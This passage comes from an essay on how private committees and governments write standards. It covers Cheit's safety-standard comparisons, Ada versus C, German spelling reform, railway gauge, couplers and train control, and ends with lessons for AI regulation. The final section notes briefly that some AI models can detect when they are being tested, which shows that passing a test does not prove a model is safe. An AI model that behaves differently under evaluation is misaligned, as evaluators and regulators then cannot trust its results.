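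This test gives "too strict" an unusual meaning. The woodstove label cost about $2.80 per stove and required very little of manufacturers, but it counts as too strict because Cheit saw no evidence of a measurable benefit. UL's standard counts as reasonable although it did not address a major cause of fires. The verdicts depend on whether a standard was worth having, and only indirectly on how much safety it required or how much detail it specified. They are also one author's judgements, and another analyst who expected more aircraft fires could easily move the FAA's rule to the middle of the scale from strict to lax.

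Cheit also asked whether each organisation tended to overestimate or underestimate costs and benefits. Underestimating costs and overestimating benefits leads to too much regulation, and the opposite errors lead to too little. All four public rules fitted the first pattern, as critics of government would expect. Among the private standards, only the one for grain fitted the second. The other three erred towards safety by overestimating benefits. The aircraft committee also underestimated costs, as the regulators did. UL and the gas committee overestimated costs, and included many requirements with no obvious effect on safety.

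Private bodies almost never calculated costs and benefits, so Cheit had to infer their errors largely from their decisions. If a committee adopted a requirement that seemed useless, he inferred that it had overestimated the benefit. The errors therefore describe the pattern of decisions well, but they are not separate evidence for it.

### Which texts were more detailed

The private standard was longer and more detailed than the public one in all four pairs. This contradicts the common view of regulators, but the comparison is uneven because the private text came first every time. The CPSC could write short rules for stoves and heaters because private standards already covered almost everything else. It might have written far more if it had started from nothing. The grain pair is more informative because it shows that a longer standard can be less exact about the most important issue, which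 in this case was dust. OSHA's rule had fewer requirements than the private standard but was much more exact about dust.

The law discouraged both sides from being precise, though in different places. Private committees feared juries, so they moved awkward details into appendices, which NFPA described as information and not requirements. Regulators worried that judges would strike down rules that lacked evidence. Courts had rejected the CPSC's warning signs for swimming pool slides and parts of its standard for matchbooks. "We cannot go to court on engineering judgment", one of its employees told Cheit. While UL could publish a guess about a steel ball, the CPSC preferred labels and deadlines because they required less technical proof.

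Over-specification was also less of a problem for UL than its page count suggests, because detailed standards do less harm when someone has the authority and expertise to approve exceptions. UL often specified the design because measuring a sheet of metal costs much less than testing whether fire will burn through it. But each standard let a manufacturer use a different design if UL found it substantially equivalent. A UL lawyer said the company applied this clause at least once a week.

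### Do private bodies settle for the lowest common denominator?

The economists George Eads and Peter Reuter suggested that the search for consensus dilutes a safety standard until even the most reluctant committee member can accept it. Cheit found this clearly in the grain standard. The industry's largest trade association opposed any rule on cleaning, and the committee tried to make the text acceptable to such critics. By 1980 a third of the document was appendix material, where members who wanted a specific figure could have it printed and opponents could say that it bound nobody. This is direct evidence that a committee can win agreement by weakening the wording, although the fear of lawsuits also encouraged weaker wording and would have done so without any consensus rule.

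The other three private texts fit the theory badly. UL's standard is a poor test of it because UL had certified woodstoves against an unpublished version for more than 25 years before it circulated a draft and sought consensus. ANSI approval then took over twenty months, but UL kept using the standard in the meantime, so objectors could delay approval without stopping UL from testing stoves. Members of five organisations at first voted against the standard. UL persuaded them all to change their votes, partly by suggesting that it would deal with creosote after further research, though it had no plans to develop a test.

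UL also had commercial reasons to be fairly demanding. Building codes, shops and insurers often require its label, so manufacturers usually have to meet even the requirements they dislike. UL inspected factories about four times a year, which helps explain why more stoves met its standard than the federal one. But manufacturers also pay for the tests, so while UL could push a company that fell below the industry's normal level of safety, it needed the support of the industry as a whole. It also had no incentive to ban a product it earned money from testing.

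Several groups on a committee may argue for safety even when no consumer organisation attends. Insurers want fewer claims, firefighters and pilots face the danger themselves, gas companies send their employees to homes where people have died, and equipment makers gain sales when a standard requires their products. Their presence does not guarantee a strict standard, however. Insurers were the largest group on the grain committee, which produced the laxest of the eight standards. The head of one of the two companies then insuring grain elevators considered it so vague that he did not keep a current copy in his office.

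Cheit gives engineers much of the credit for strict private standards. They outnumbered every other profession on the three committees, none of which included a lawyer or an economist. Engineers readily added safety margins to equipment without asking whether each was worth the money. They were much less willing to tell managers how to run a workplace, or to protect people who ignored the instructions. NFPA's aircraft standard fits this pattern, since it calls for a generous supply of extinguishers but makes training optional. The standard may also have been strict because hardly anyone had to obey it. Cheit found no evidence that airlines or aircraft makers used it, and members can agree more easily on an expensive requirement if nobody expects to pay for it.

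Government agencies had what Cheit calls an "enforcement ethic", which he associates with lawyers. Officials wanted to prevent every injury, including those that people brought on themselves, and found it hard to accept less than full compliance. This would explain why the CPSC pressed on with a label that most stoves already carried. The contrast between professions is not strict, since a fire protection engineer led OSHA's work on grain and lawyers had little influence on the content of the FAA's rule.

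Private bodies usually started early and revised their standards, whereas agencies tended to act once, often after a disaster. NFPA's grain committee was at work more than fifty years before OSHA considered a rule, and it revised its standard at least five times. But NFPA reissued its aircraft standard three times between 1965 and 1973 with almost no changes, and still asked for only three extinguishers on any aircraft with more than 61 passengers when jumbo jets carried over 300. Private bodies knew the products better but had weaker information about accidents, and Cheit thought government was better placed to collect injury data and pay for research.

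### How voluntary detail became federal law

OSHA took ten years to produce its grain rule, but it had adopted its first standards, about 4,400 of them, in a month in 1971. Nichols and Zeckhauser, in *Government comes to the workplace*, trace these "interim" standards to existing federal regulations and to voluntary codes by bodies such as ANSI. Diver puts the number that came from private bodies in the thousands, while Cheit puts it in the hundreds. One standard required toilet seats to be split instead of round, and others had been obsolete for years.

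Congress had included the voluntary codes partly to reassure employers, who feared that OSHA would otherwise invent arbitrary rules. The plan failed because the codes represented industry less well than their name suggested. According to Nichols and Zeckhauser, the committees consisted mostly of safety experts, and few members knew or cared much about production or costs. This did little harm while companies could ignore rules that seemed pointless. When OSHA added inspections and fines, employers were appalled to discover what the codes contained. OSHA became a symbol of misguided federal regulation, largely because of detailed rules that private committees had written.

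A government that makes a voluntary AI standard compulsory could repeat the mistake, because the standard's writers may have assumed that developers would skip any parts that did not suit them. Private authorship alone did not cause the problem. In 1988 OSHA adopted another group of private safety standards, which it had chosen more carefully, and Cheit reports no measurable opposition.

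## Language standards: Ada, C and German spelling

OSHA made standards written by others compulsory. In the same decade, the US Defense Department set out to create its own standard, a programming language later named Ada, and eventually ordered its programmers and contractors to use it. Ada's main rival, C, was developed at AT&T's Bell Laboratories and spread widely before a committee working under ANSI's rules wrote down what most C programmers already did.

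A programming language standard specifies what programmers may write and what must happen when a computer runs it. Compilers translate a program into instructions for a particular machine. If they all follow the standard, the same program works on different machines, so language standards are mainly interoperability standards. They also affect safety, because a language can make dangerous mistakes easy or hard.

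### How the Defense Department created Ada

Between 1968 and 1973 the cost of the US Department of Defense's computer systems rose by 51 per cent, although hardware was getting much cheaper. The National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997), a review that the department later requested, repeats an estimate that its systems used at least 450 languages and dialects. Often only the company that had written a system could maintain it.

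The department set out requirements before turning to the design. A working group circulated a first list, called Strawman, in April 1975. It revised the list through Woodenman, Tinman and two versions of Ironman, and issued the final one, Steelman, in June 1978. In the early rounds, the armed services sent drafts to their own staff and to outside contractors, and a research institute reconciled the replies. Arthur Evans, one of the experts who replied, thought Strawman contradictory and wildly overambitious. In an account reproduced in Wheeler's *Steelman On-Line*, Evans says the flaws were deliberate, because an earlier draft had drawn no responses and experts who would not have bothered to help were happy to point out mistakes.

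Steelman listed what the language had to provide, such as true-or-false variables and ways to recover from errors and run several tasks at once. Competing teams designed languages to meet the list. AdaCore, a company that sells Ada tools, dates the competition from August 1977, when the requirements were still in draft. The department chose four contractors and identified their designs only by colour, so reviewers would judge them without bias. Green, from a team at CII Honeywell Bull, won in April 1979. The department published Ada as a military standard in 1980. According to Ada Home's *The Language*, the designers revised it in response to hundreds of comments from universities and companies around the world. ANSI approved it as a national standard in 1983, and ISO adopted the same text in 1987.

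Ada compilers had to pass an extensive set of tests, first published in 1983, to count as conforming. Each certificate covered one version of a compiler on specified computers for a limited time. The Ada Joint Program Office's *Ada Validation Certificate* (1997) for a compiler from the Irvine Compiler Corporation was valid for nine months. Fixed tests work better for compilers than for AI models, because the language standard defines the correct result.

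The department also banned subsets and supersets, so a compiler had to implement the whole language and could add nothing to it. This prevented dialects, but Wheeler considers it a terrible mistake. Early Ada compilers often cost orders of magnitude more than others, and a typical PC needed extra memory cards to load one. Wheeler thinks a standard subset without the multitasking features would have made Ada far more practical on the computers of the time. If he is right, the ban was over-specification, since it excluded cheap compilers that would have been good enough for many programs. But the ban was not the only cause of the expense, since Robert Dewar, a computer scientist who later co-founded AdaCore, found a way to meet Ada's main requirements with a much smaller and cheaper compiler.

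### The mandate and its end

In 1983 the department required Ada for all new mission-critical software, and in 1987 it extended the rule to most of its other software. To use another language, a project needed a waiver from a very senior office. The project had to choose the language from an approved list and show that it would cost less than Ada over the system's lifetime.

The National Research Council found that many projects ignored the rule. The department had granted only 31 waivers since 1992, far fewer than the number of projects not using Ada. In 1994 Ada accounted for 33 per cent of the mission-critical code written in general-purpose languages of its generation. C accounted for 22 per cent, although it had never been on the approved list. Other managers used Ada where it was not worth the cost because they feared that asking for a waiver would look bad, and some rejected useful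 tools for designing screen displays because the tools did not produce Ada code. If every project had complied, the waiver offices would not have had the expertise to judge all the requests.

The department had also hoped that Ada would spread to commercial software. By the mid-1990s, only 2 per cent of computer applications in the United States and fewer than 5 per cent of professional programmers used it. In two newspapers' job advertisements, Ada made up under 3 per cent of mentions of languages and tools, while C and C++, an extension of C, each made up over 23 per cent. Only 6 of the 53 leading computer science departments taught Ada. Good Ada compilers had taken several years to appear, whereas C compilers were easier to build and were usually the first available for a new chip. Commercial software had meanwhile grown so much that the department was no longer a dominant customer.

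The review recommended that the department drop its Ada requirement except for "warfighting" software, such as weapon control and battlefield communications, where reliability was vital and there were few commercial products to buy. It also said the department should spend about $15 million a year on supporting Ada or abandon the mandate entirely. An aerospace industry association wanted developers to choose for themselves, but the National Research Council feared that bidders would offer cheap, fragile software and that many procurement officials could not tell it from reliable software.

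In April 1997 Paige, the official who had requested the review, ended the mandate for all software. His memo, *Use of the Ada Programming Language* (Paige, 1997), told the armed services to choose languages on engineering grounds, with Ada as one candidate, and said they no longer needed waivers. This went further than the review's main recommendation, but the review had also advised dropping the requirement if the department cut its support for Ada to almost nothing, which it was already planning to do. *It's curtains for the Ada Joint Program Office* (Route Fifty, 1998) reported that the Ada office was due to close in September 1998. ISO continued to publish new editions of the language.

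### Was Ada software better?

The review collected figures on finished projects. The most useful ones compare Ada with C and C++:

| Type of software | Cost per line: Ada | Cost per line: C | Defects per 1,000 lines: Ada | Defects: C | Defects: C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compilers and programming tools | $6.60 | $10.50 | 0.10 | 0.68 | – |
| Military information systems | $30 | $25 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
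| Embedded weapon systems | $150 | $175 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Lines of code are an awkward unit because a line can do more in one language than in another. Zeigler's study, the source of the first row, allowed for this. Ada needed 109 lines per feature and C needed 94, but C still cost 1.37 times as much per feature and had 5.9 times as many defects. Zeigler also made a good case that differences in staff and in the difficulty of the work did not explain the gap. But the programmers were experienced and worked in stable teams, so other organisations might not see the same benefit from Ada.

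NASA compared Ada with Fortran, an older language, and found 2.1 defects per thousand lines in Ada and 4.8 in Fortran. It also credited Ada with large savings because Ada projects reused more of their code, but Fortran teams achieved comparable gains when they adopted the same approach to reuse. A later NASA study still estimated that developing the same functions cost 40 per cent less in Ada. Ada made up 70 per cent of the code developed for the Boeing 777, but Boeing found no correlation between a system's language and the number of problems in it.

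The National Research Council concluded that Ada led to fewer defects, but that the evidence on cost was too weak to prove an advantage. Its data were poor because supporters of Ada had collected far more information than users of other languages, and successful projects may have been more willing to report their results. Two of the firms represented on the review committee sold Ada products. Even the two best sources, Zeigler and NASA, found that design, testing and other working methods mattered more than the language. Still, the department seems to have produced a good language for critical software, and its low adoption outside defence does not show that the standard was technically bad.

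### What the C committee left open

ANSI's *Rationale for American National Standard for Information Systems* explains the decisions behind the first C standard, from 1989. The committee had about fifty active members, including computer manufacturers, compiler vendors, programmers and academics. Its instructions were to codify common existing practice. The committee tried to keep existing programs valid, but assumed that every compiler would have to change somewhat.

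C already ran on very different machines, and the committee did not want to force them all to behave alike. It put the matters it left open into three categories:

- Unspecified behaviour: the compiler may produce any of several results, and its maker need not say which. If a program adds the results of two functions, for example, either function may run first.
- Implementation-defined behaviour: the compiler's maker chooses and must document the choice. One example is whether C's basic character type can hold negative numbers.
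- Undefined behaviour: the standard sets no requirements for the result. Examples include reading past the end of a list and producing a signed whole number too large for its type.

The committee allowed some of this freedom for speed. It let many operations follow whatever the machine's hardware did, because a single rule would have made programs slower on some machines. It allowed some because certain errors are hard for a compiler to detect. But the committee also wanted vendors to be able to keep popular extensions and still claim conformity. This last reason looks more like the bargain that critics of consensus bodies describe, in which members agree because each can continue in its own way.

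The committee was much more exact where it thought variety did harm. Compilers handled preprocessing, an early stage that includes inserting text from other files, in different ways. The standard therefore set out the stages of translation in order and settled small details, such as that a comment could not begin in one file and end in another. The committee required very little of error messages. A compiler had to report certain errors, but it could just print "syntax error" without saying where the error was.

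Unlike the Defense Department, the committee refused to supply a set of tests for compilers. Writing the tests would have been a lot of work, and members worried that concrete examples might carry more weight than the text of the standard. They were also concerned about the legal implications, as the private safety committees were when they avoided precise clauses.

### A safety check that a compiler may delete

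Suppose that a C program adds 100 to a number *a* that a user has typed in. On a typical computer, the largest number that C's ordinary integer type can hold is 2,147,483,647. Adding 100 to that number usually makes it "wrap around" to −2,147,483,549, much as a car's odometer returns to zero. A program that uses the result as a length or a price could then go badly wrong. A programmer who knows about wrapping might add a check:

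`if (a + 100 < a) reject();`

The check works if the addition wraps, since the sum is then smaller than *a*. But the C standard leaves signed overflow undefined, so a compiler's designers may treat it as something that never happens. Without overflow, *a* + 100 is always greater than *a*, and the condition can never be true. The compiler may therefore delete the whole line to save time. When a user types 2,147,483,647, nothing rejects it. The correct check compares the numbers before adding them:

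`if (a > INT_MAX - 100) reject();`

Here `INT_MAX` is C's name for the largest permitted value, and no step can overflow.

In *assert(int+100 > int) optimized away*, the user felix-gcc (2007) reported a case like this to the developers of GCC, a widely used free compiler. The developers closed the report as invalid because the program broke the rules of C, and pointed out that GCC had a setting that made overflow wrap. Felix-gcc wanted that setting on by default, since many existing programs depended on such checks for security and nobody was going to inspect them all.

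The next year, the CERT Coordination Center's *C compilers may silently discard some wraparound checks* (2008) warned the public that compilers may remove similar checks on memory addresses and need not tell programmers when they do. A reply, *GCC vs. CERT*, called the warning unfortunate and argued that removing the checks was always valid in standard C.

Nobody in these disputes seriously doubted what the C standard allowed. Whether it specified too little depends on its purpose, because the freedom it gives compilers helps programs run fast on many machines but can also let compilers remove a security check.

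The gain in speed is also disputed. GNU's *Optimizations That Break Wraparound Arithmetic* explains that a compiler can simplify (*i* × 2000) ÷ 1000 to *i* × 2, but only if it can ignore possible overflow in the multiplication. Felix-gcc timed several programs with and without the wrapping setting and found almost no difference, but Lopes, in *Undefined Behavior Optimizations in C*, cited a loop that ran 39 per cent faster with an optimisation of this general kind. In a later, broader study, *Exploiting Undefined Behavior in C/C++ Programs for Optimization*, Popescu and Lopes (2025) found that where giving up such optimisations slows a program, small improvements elsewhere in the compiler can often recover the loss. The case for leaving so much undefined may therefore be weaker now than it was in 1989.

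### How far the contrast holds

Ada is better described as a mixed arrangement than as a purely government standard. The Defense Department set the requirements and chose the winning design, which were the most important decisions, but ANSI and ISO both approved the language after years of consultation that was probably wider than many committees manage. Comparing Ada with C therefore gives less support than it seems to for the common view that governments fix too much and committees too little.

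The mandate was also a purchasing rule, not a regulation, so a bank could legally write its software in C. Ada's commercial failure therefore shows that a large customer has limited influence once the market outgrows it. A regulator with authority over the whole market would not have faced that limit, though it might have had just as much trouble with waivers.

The two languages were also at different stages when they became standards. C had been in use for years, so its committee could see which features worked. Ada was new, and compiler makers had to work out how to build it after the text was largely fixed. The C committee did less well when it moved from recording practice to inventing features. Sebor (2022), in *Interpreting the C23 Charter*, recounts that compiler makers were slow to adopt the 1999 edition, partly because there was little demand for some of its new features. The committee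 then adopted a rule of "no invention, without exception" for the next edition, published in 2011, but broke it by including a set of functions to stop programs writing past the end of a block of memory. Only one implementation of these functions existed, and it did not conform to the specification its own developers had written. More than a decade later, few others had appeared, and those also had serious problems.

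A consensus body can therefore also standardise untested details. The maturity of a technology may matter as much as who writes the standard, which is a reason to be cautious about standardising AI testing methods that few laboratories have tried.

### The push for memory-safe languages

Attackers can take control of a program by exploiting memory errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. Microsoft and Google have each attributed about 70 per cent of the serious security flaws in some of their main products to such errors. Memory-safe languages such as Java and Rust prevent most of these errors automatically, while programmers using C and C++ mostly have to prevent them themselves.

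In 2022 the US National Security Agency began urging software makers to switch to memory-safe languages where possible. Its list of examples later included Ada. In January 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI called it dangerous to start a new product line for critical infrastructure in C or C++ when a memory-safe alternative was readily available. They also asked makers of existing products to publish a plan by the start of 2026 for dealing with memory errors. The guidance carried no penalties. It was also much less prescriptive than the Ada mandate because it let developers choose among many languages.

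The C++ committee, which works under ISO and IEC, considered two main responses. One proposal, Safe C++, would have added a memory-safe form of the language with checks modelled on Rust's. The other, supported by C++'s creator Bjarne Stroustrup, would define "profiles", sets of restrictions that programmers could switch on for ordinary C++ code. The committee preferred profiles, which would require fewer changes to existing programs. But in 2025 it decided they were not ready for the 2026 edition of the standard and should be developed separately.

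That edition does contain smaller improvements. It defines an optional "hardened" version of the standard library, which checks for some out-of-range accesses. Reading an ordinary local variable before giving it a value is still an error, but it is no longer undefined behaviour, so compilers no longer have complete freedom in how they handle it. Signed integer overflow remains undefined. The committee has moved towards safety, but mostly by adding options and limiting what compilers may do in particular cases. The governments ask for considerably more in their guidance.

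### German spelling

German has official spelling rules, which schools and public offices must follow. In July 1996 Germany, Austria, Switzerland and several other countries agreed on a reform that linguists had spent years preparing. It aimed to make the rules more regular. For example, *daß* ("that") became *dass*, and the verb *kennenlernen* ("to get to know") became two words, *kennen lernen*.

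Many writers objected, and Günter Grass and others signed a protest that October. In 1998 Germany's Constitutional Court allowed education ministers to introduce the reform in schools without a new statute, but people outside schools and public offices could still spell as they liked. Voters in Schleswig-Holstein rejected the reform in a referendum that year, and the state parliament overruled them in 1999. The *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, a leading newspaper, returned to the old spelling in 2000, and other large publishers announced in 2004 that they would do the same. Children were then learning a different spelling system at school from the one they read in the newspaper.

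The governments responded by creating a broader Council for German Orthography, in which publishers, journalists, writers and teachers sit alongside linguists. It needs a two-thirds majority to propose a change, and governments still have to approve the result. Its revision, which took effect in 2006, kept *dass* but reversed or relaxed some of the most unpopular rules, especially on when to join words. For example, it allowed both *kennenlernen* and *kennen lernen*. The *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* adopted most of the revised rules in 2007.

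The ministers could impose the reform on schools, but they needed the publishers' cooperation to make it the common standard. The council won that cooperation partly by allowing more than one spelling of some words. This made the rules less uniform but did little harm, since readers understand either spelling.

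## Railway standards: track gauge, couplers and train control

A train built for one track gauge, the distance between the rails, cannot run on another. Where two gauges met in the nineteenth century, passengers had to change trains and porters moved the freight by hand. Britain tried to solve the problem by law, while railways in the southern United States, which were also fixing prices at the time, solved it by agreement.

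### Britain's gauge law

George Stephenson, the engineer of the first railway designed entirely for steam trains, gave it a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches. *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks* (Puffert, 2001) reports that Stephenson copied the gauge of the coal tramways in his home region, adding half an inch to give the wheels more room. Isambard Kingdom Brunel chose 7 feet for the Great Western Railway, which ran west from London. Brunel thought a broad gauge would allow better trains and expected the line to exchange little traffic with others.

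By 1845 the two gauges met at Gloucester, and the government appointed three commissioners to investigate. In their report, published in The Spectator's *Uniformity of Gauge* in May 1846, they called the break of gauge "a very serious evil". They had watched both sides run trial trains, in which the broad-gauge engines were faster with the same load and could usually pull more at the same speed. The commissioners still preferred the narrow gauge because it suited ordinary freight, cost less to build and already covered 1,901 miles, compared with 274 for the broad gauge. Several engineers had told them that five feet or more would be better than 4 feet 8½ inches, so they did not claim that the narrow gauge was ideal.

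Converting the broad-gauge lines would have cost about £1 million. The commissioners did not think the public should pay, or that the companies should, since Parliament had approved their lines. They recommended the narrow gauge for all new railways and hoped someone would find an "equitable means" of dealing with the existing broad-gauge lines.

The government then weakened this advice. In the debate that June, according to Hansard's *Commons Chamber*, Sir George Clerk of the Board of Trade asked to exempt lines south of the London to Bristol route, short branches and several railways that Parliament had already approved. He argued that railways were in their infancy and that engineers should still be able to experiment with the wider gauge.

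Parliament's *Railway Regulation (Gauge) Act, 1846* made it illegal to build a passenger railway in Great Britain to any gauge other than 4 feet 8½ inches, with a penalty of £10 per mile per day. But it exempted existing lines and any railway whose own Act, "present or future", set a different gauge. It also banned altering the gauge of a passenger railway, which on its face covered conversions to the standard gauge.

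The broad gauge kept growing for years. History Today's *The Battle of the Gauges* counts around thirty stations where the gauge still changed in 1866, and cites an estimate that each change added as much to transport costs as twenty extra miles. The Great Western laid a third rail on some routes so both kinds of train could use them, and converted its system in stages from 1868. In the last stage, on a weekend in May 1892, 4,200 workers converted 171 miles of route, according to the Friends of the National Railway Museum. Network Rail's *Why the end of the gauge war didn’t standardise Britain’s railway* (2021) notes that the companies received no compensation.

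The delay lasted 46 years because Parliament had exempted the railways that caused the problem, which left them free to convert when they chose. The wording of the standard played no part, since anyone could check whether a line complied by measuring the distance between the rails.

A strict law could also have set the wrong gauge. Canada's legislators learned from Britain's trouble that a country needs a single gauge, and in 1851 they imposed one of 5 feet 6 inches. Puffert's *Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways* recounts that the law overrode the plans of an Ontario railway that wanted to match its American neighbours. That railway began adding a third rail at the American gauge in 1865, and Canada's largest broad-gauge company started converting in 1872.

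### Thirteen thousand miles in two days

By the early 1880s most American railways used Stephenson's gauge, but about 70 per cent of the track in the South was 5 feet wide. At the boundary, steam hoists lifted each freight car while workers exchanged its wheels. Several lines on the edge of the region converted between 1881 and 1885, which created new breaks of gauge for their neighbours. Managers of the major southern railways then agreed to convert together, and in February 1886 they chose the dates.

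Traffic stopped on 30 May. Over the next 36 hours, crews pulled the spikes along 13,000 miles of track, moved one rail three inches inwards and fixed it down again. The new gauge was 4 feet 9 inches, to match the Pennsylvania Railroad, an important connection. Standard-gauge trains could run on it because it was only half an inch wider. Ten years later the American Railway Association confirmed 4 feet 8½ inches as the standard in a non-binding resolution, and railways adjusted most of the wider track over the next several years.

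The southern railways' conversion was cheap. *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (Gross, 2019) puts the total at $1.2 million or more, while Puffert's figure of $150 a mile implies nearly $2 million. One railway spent about 1.6 times what its breaks of gauge had directly cost it in the previous year. The British estimate was about £3,650 a mile, more than a hundred times Puffert's figure at the exchange rate of the day. Britain would have had to move the rails more than two feet closer together and alter or replace the engines and carriages. The speed of the southern conversion is therefore only weak evidence that agreement works better than law.

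### What the cartel did with the savings

The southern railways had an unusual advantage in reaching agreement because most belonged to the Southern Railway & Steamship Association, a cartel that set freight rates for its members and divided the traffic among them. Gross used the cartel's records to find out who benefited from the new gauge.

The data cover 52 routes from four northern ports to thirteen inland southern cities, for three years before the gauge change and four years after. Freight could go all the way by rail, or by steamship and then by a southern railway. Steamships avoided the break of gauge, so they provide a comparison for the all-rail routes. Long routes provide a second comparison, because a fixed delay where the gauges met matters less on a long journey.

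On the shorter routes, the railways' share of traffic rose from 40 to 56 per cent. Gross estimates that on the shortest routes, about 500 miles long, all-rail traffic increased by half and steamship traffic fell by 30 per cent. The effect disappeared beyond about 700 miles. But total freight grew no faster on short routes than on long ones. On the 36 routes with price records, the cartel's rates stayed the same in the year after the conversion, apart from small increases on two. Customers got faster service, but the railways did not pass on their savings.

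Gross argues that the cartel both helped the conversion and limited its benefits. It gave the railways a place to plan, and high rates assured them of recovering their costs. This part of the argument depends on an economic model, since nobody can observe the same railways without a cartel. Other regions dealt with gauge differences in other ways. Two American companies paid much of the cost of the third rail in Ontario, and the Pennsylvania Railroad leased lines in Ohio and changed their gauge. In all these cases, whoever stood to gain from a common gauge either owned the track or helped to pay for it. The British commissioners had failed to arrange this.

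### Automatic couplers

Gauge mostly affected convenience and cost, but the way Americans coupled railway cars killed people. A worker stood between two cars as they met, guided an iron link into a socket and dropped a pin through it. Thousands lost fingers, limbs or their lives, according to Trains, a railway magazine.

Inventors patented thousands of alternative couplers. In 1885 the Master Car Builders' Association, a trade body for the officials in charge of railway cars, tested dozens of them at Buffalo. In 1887 it chose a type invented by Eli Janney, in which two hinged iron knuckles lock together when the cars touch. Janney's company gave up its patent rights over the shape of the gripping faces, so other manufacturers could make compatible couplers.

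The committee had done its technical work well, but six years later only about a quarter of cars had automatic couplers of any kind. Freight cars travelled all over the country, so a railway that paid for a new coupler gained little until other companies' cars had one too. Mixing old and new types could be even more dangerous than using the link and pin alone. Railways also paid for few of the injuries, because courts often held that workers who knew about a danger had accepted the risk.

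Several states passed their own laws, which conflicted. *This Day in Labor History* (2022) describes how this eventually led the American Railway Association to support a federal rule. In March 1893 Congress passed *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*, known as the Safety Appliance Act. From 1898, cars in interstate traffic had to have "couplers coupling automatically by impact", which workers could release without going between the cars. The Act did not mention Janney's design or any other. Under the Act, workers injured by equipment that broke the law were no longer treated as having accepted the risk.

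Congress was much more exact about the drawbar, the bar that connects the coupler to the car, because couplers at different heights may not meet properly. But it let the industry choose the height. The American Railway Association had ninety days to set a standard height for each track gauge and the maximum variation between loaded and empty cars. If it failed, the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, had to decide by July 1894. Railways could not use cars outside the limits in interstate traffic after July 1895.

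The association met its deadline. Its standard, as the U.S. Supreme Court later recorded, required a freight car's drawbar on standard-gauge track to be between 31½ and 34½ inches above the rails. A railway argued that Congress had no right to delegate the choice of height, but the court rejected that argument in 1908. Similar backstops appear in telecommunications law and in the EU's common specifications for AI.

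The coupler clause did not explicitly require different types of automatic coupler to work together. In 1900 a worker named Johnson had to join a locomotive to a dining car. Their automatic couplers were of different types and would not couple with each other, so Johnson went between the vehicles and lost a hand. Lexplug's *Johnson v. Southern Pacific Co* explains that a federal appeals court ruled for the railway. In 1903 Congress added that the rule applied whatever types of coupler met. In 1904, in *Johnson v. Southern Pacific Company*, the Supreme Court decided that even the original wording, read in the light of its purpose, required the two couplers to work together.

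The clause lasted because it described a result. It still appeared almost word for word in the Federal Railroad Administration's *United States Safety Appliance Standards* (1977). The industry kept improving the design without a new law, and in 1916 it adopted a coupler whose parts any of the industry's suppliers could make. The private committee specified the coupler's design and Congress specified its performance, much as private bodies wrote the longer texts in Cheit's four pairs.

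### Did the Act save lives?

The regulator extended the coupler deadline twice, to August 1900. By then nearly all cars had automatic couplers. The railways' reports to the regulator give these approximate figures for their employees:

| Year to June | Killed while coupling | Killed in other ways | Injured while coupling | Injured in other ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 430 | 2,300 | 11,300 | 20,500 |
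| 1901 | 200 | 2,500 | 2,800 | 38,400 |

Coupling deaths more than halved and coupling injuries fell by three-quarters, although the workforce grew by over a fifth. Deaths from other causes rose slightly, so a general improvement in railway safety cannot explain the drop. A general decline in reporting cannot explain it either, because other recorded injuries nearly doubled.

The Act deserves only some of the credit. Railways were fitting automatic couplers before 1893 and would have fitted more without the Act. Freight cars became larger, so the same load needed fewer couplings. The Act also required handholds on cars from 1895, which made it safer to work between them, and the uniform drawbar height probably helped too. Still, the pace of adoption is good evidence that the law mattered. Six years after the committee's choice, about a quarter of cars had automatic couplers, and seven years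 after the Act, almost all of them did.

### Train control in the United States and Europe

Positive train control, a modern American counterpart, stops a train automatically if the driver is about to miss a signal or is going too fast. Accident investigators had recommended such systems for decades, but few railways had installed them. In September 2008 a commuter train in Los Angeles passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people, and Congress acted within weeks.

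Like the 1893 Act, the law specified results. The system had to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, entry into work zones and movement through a switch left in the wrong position. It also had to work when one company's train ran on another's track. Railways chose the technology, and the regulator approved their plans.

The deadline was the end of 2015. Railways struggled with software, radio frequencies and permits for thousands of antennas, and that autumn several warned that they would have to stop some services. Congress gave them until the end of 2018, with a possible extension to 2020. In December 2020 the regulator announced that the system was working on all of the roughly 57,500 miles required. After the original deadline but before that announcement, an Amtrak train derailed at excessive speed in Washington State on a line where the system was not yet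 in use, killing three people.

The regulator had estimated the cost at about $10 billion to $13 billion over twenty years, and the safety benefits at less than $1 billion. Even if the estimate missed some benefits, the mandate would probably count as too strict under the test Cheit used. The strictness came mainly from Congress requiring an expensive result on a large part of the network, since it had left the design open.

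European countries, by contrast, had more than twenty incompatible signalling systems, so an international locomotive might need several sets of equipment. The European Train Control System was meant to replace them all. Signalling companies drafted much of the specification, and the EU made it compulsory for new main lines and many upgrades. The specification is far more detailed than the American law because equipment on the track must exchange precisely defined messages with equipment on the train.

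Despite the detail, countries adopted different versions of the system, selected different optional functions and added their own operating rules. A locomotive approved in one country often needed new software and more tests before it could cross the border. The European Court of Auditors found in 2017 that the system covered only 8 per cent of the main corridors due to have it by 2030. Railways also had to pay for it while keeping their old equipment, and many saw little immediate gain.

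### From couplers to AI models

Some AI standards resemble track gauge. The essay *How should AI be regulated?* uses railway companies' negotiation of a common track width as a model for AI standards, and suggests that AI companies could negotiate a shared way of watermarking chatbot text. A format for test records would be similar. Developers may disagree about which format is best, but they can easily check whether a record follows the one they chose. The drawbar clause is a useful precedent for such standards. Under it, the industry picks the number by a fixed date, or the regulator does.

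The coupler clause is harder to copy for AI. An inspector could push two cars together and see at once whether they joined, and the couplers would work the same way the next day with nobody watching. No comparable test can show that an AI model is safe, since a model that passes may still fail when a prompt is reworded, and some models can detect when they are being tested. The railways also had a working coupler six years before the Act, whereas AI developers have no method of making a model reliably safe that a law could require.

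Johnson's accident is a closer parallel to AI, because each coupler worked with others of its own type and the danger arose only when somebody combined different types. An AI model can likewise pass its developer's tests and then become dangerous when another company connects it to email, a bank account or other models. *How should AI be regulated?* reports a stronger claim by the computer scientist Andrew Ng, that safety is a property of the application and not of the underlying model. The history of couplers does not support so strong a claim, since the link and pin was dangerous on every train. But it suggests that AI standards should cover combinations as well as individual models.

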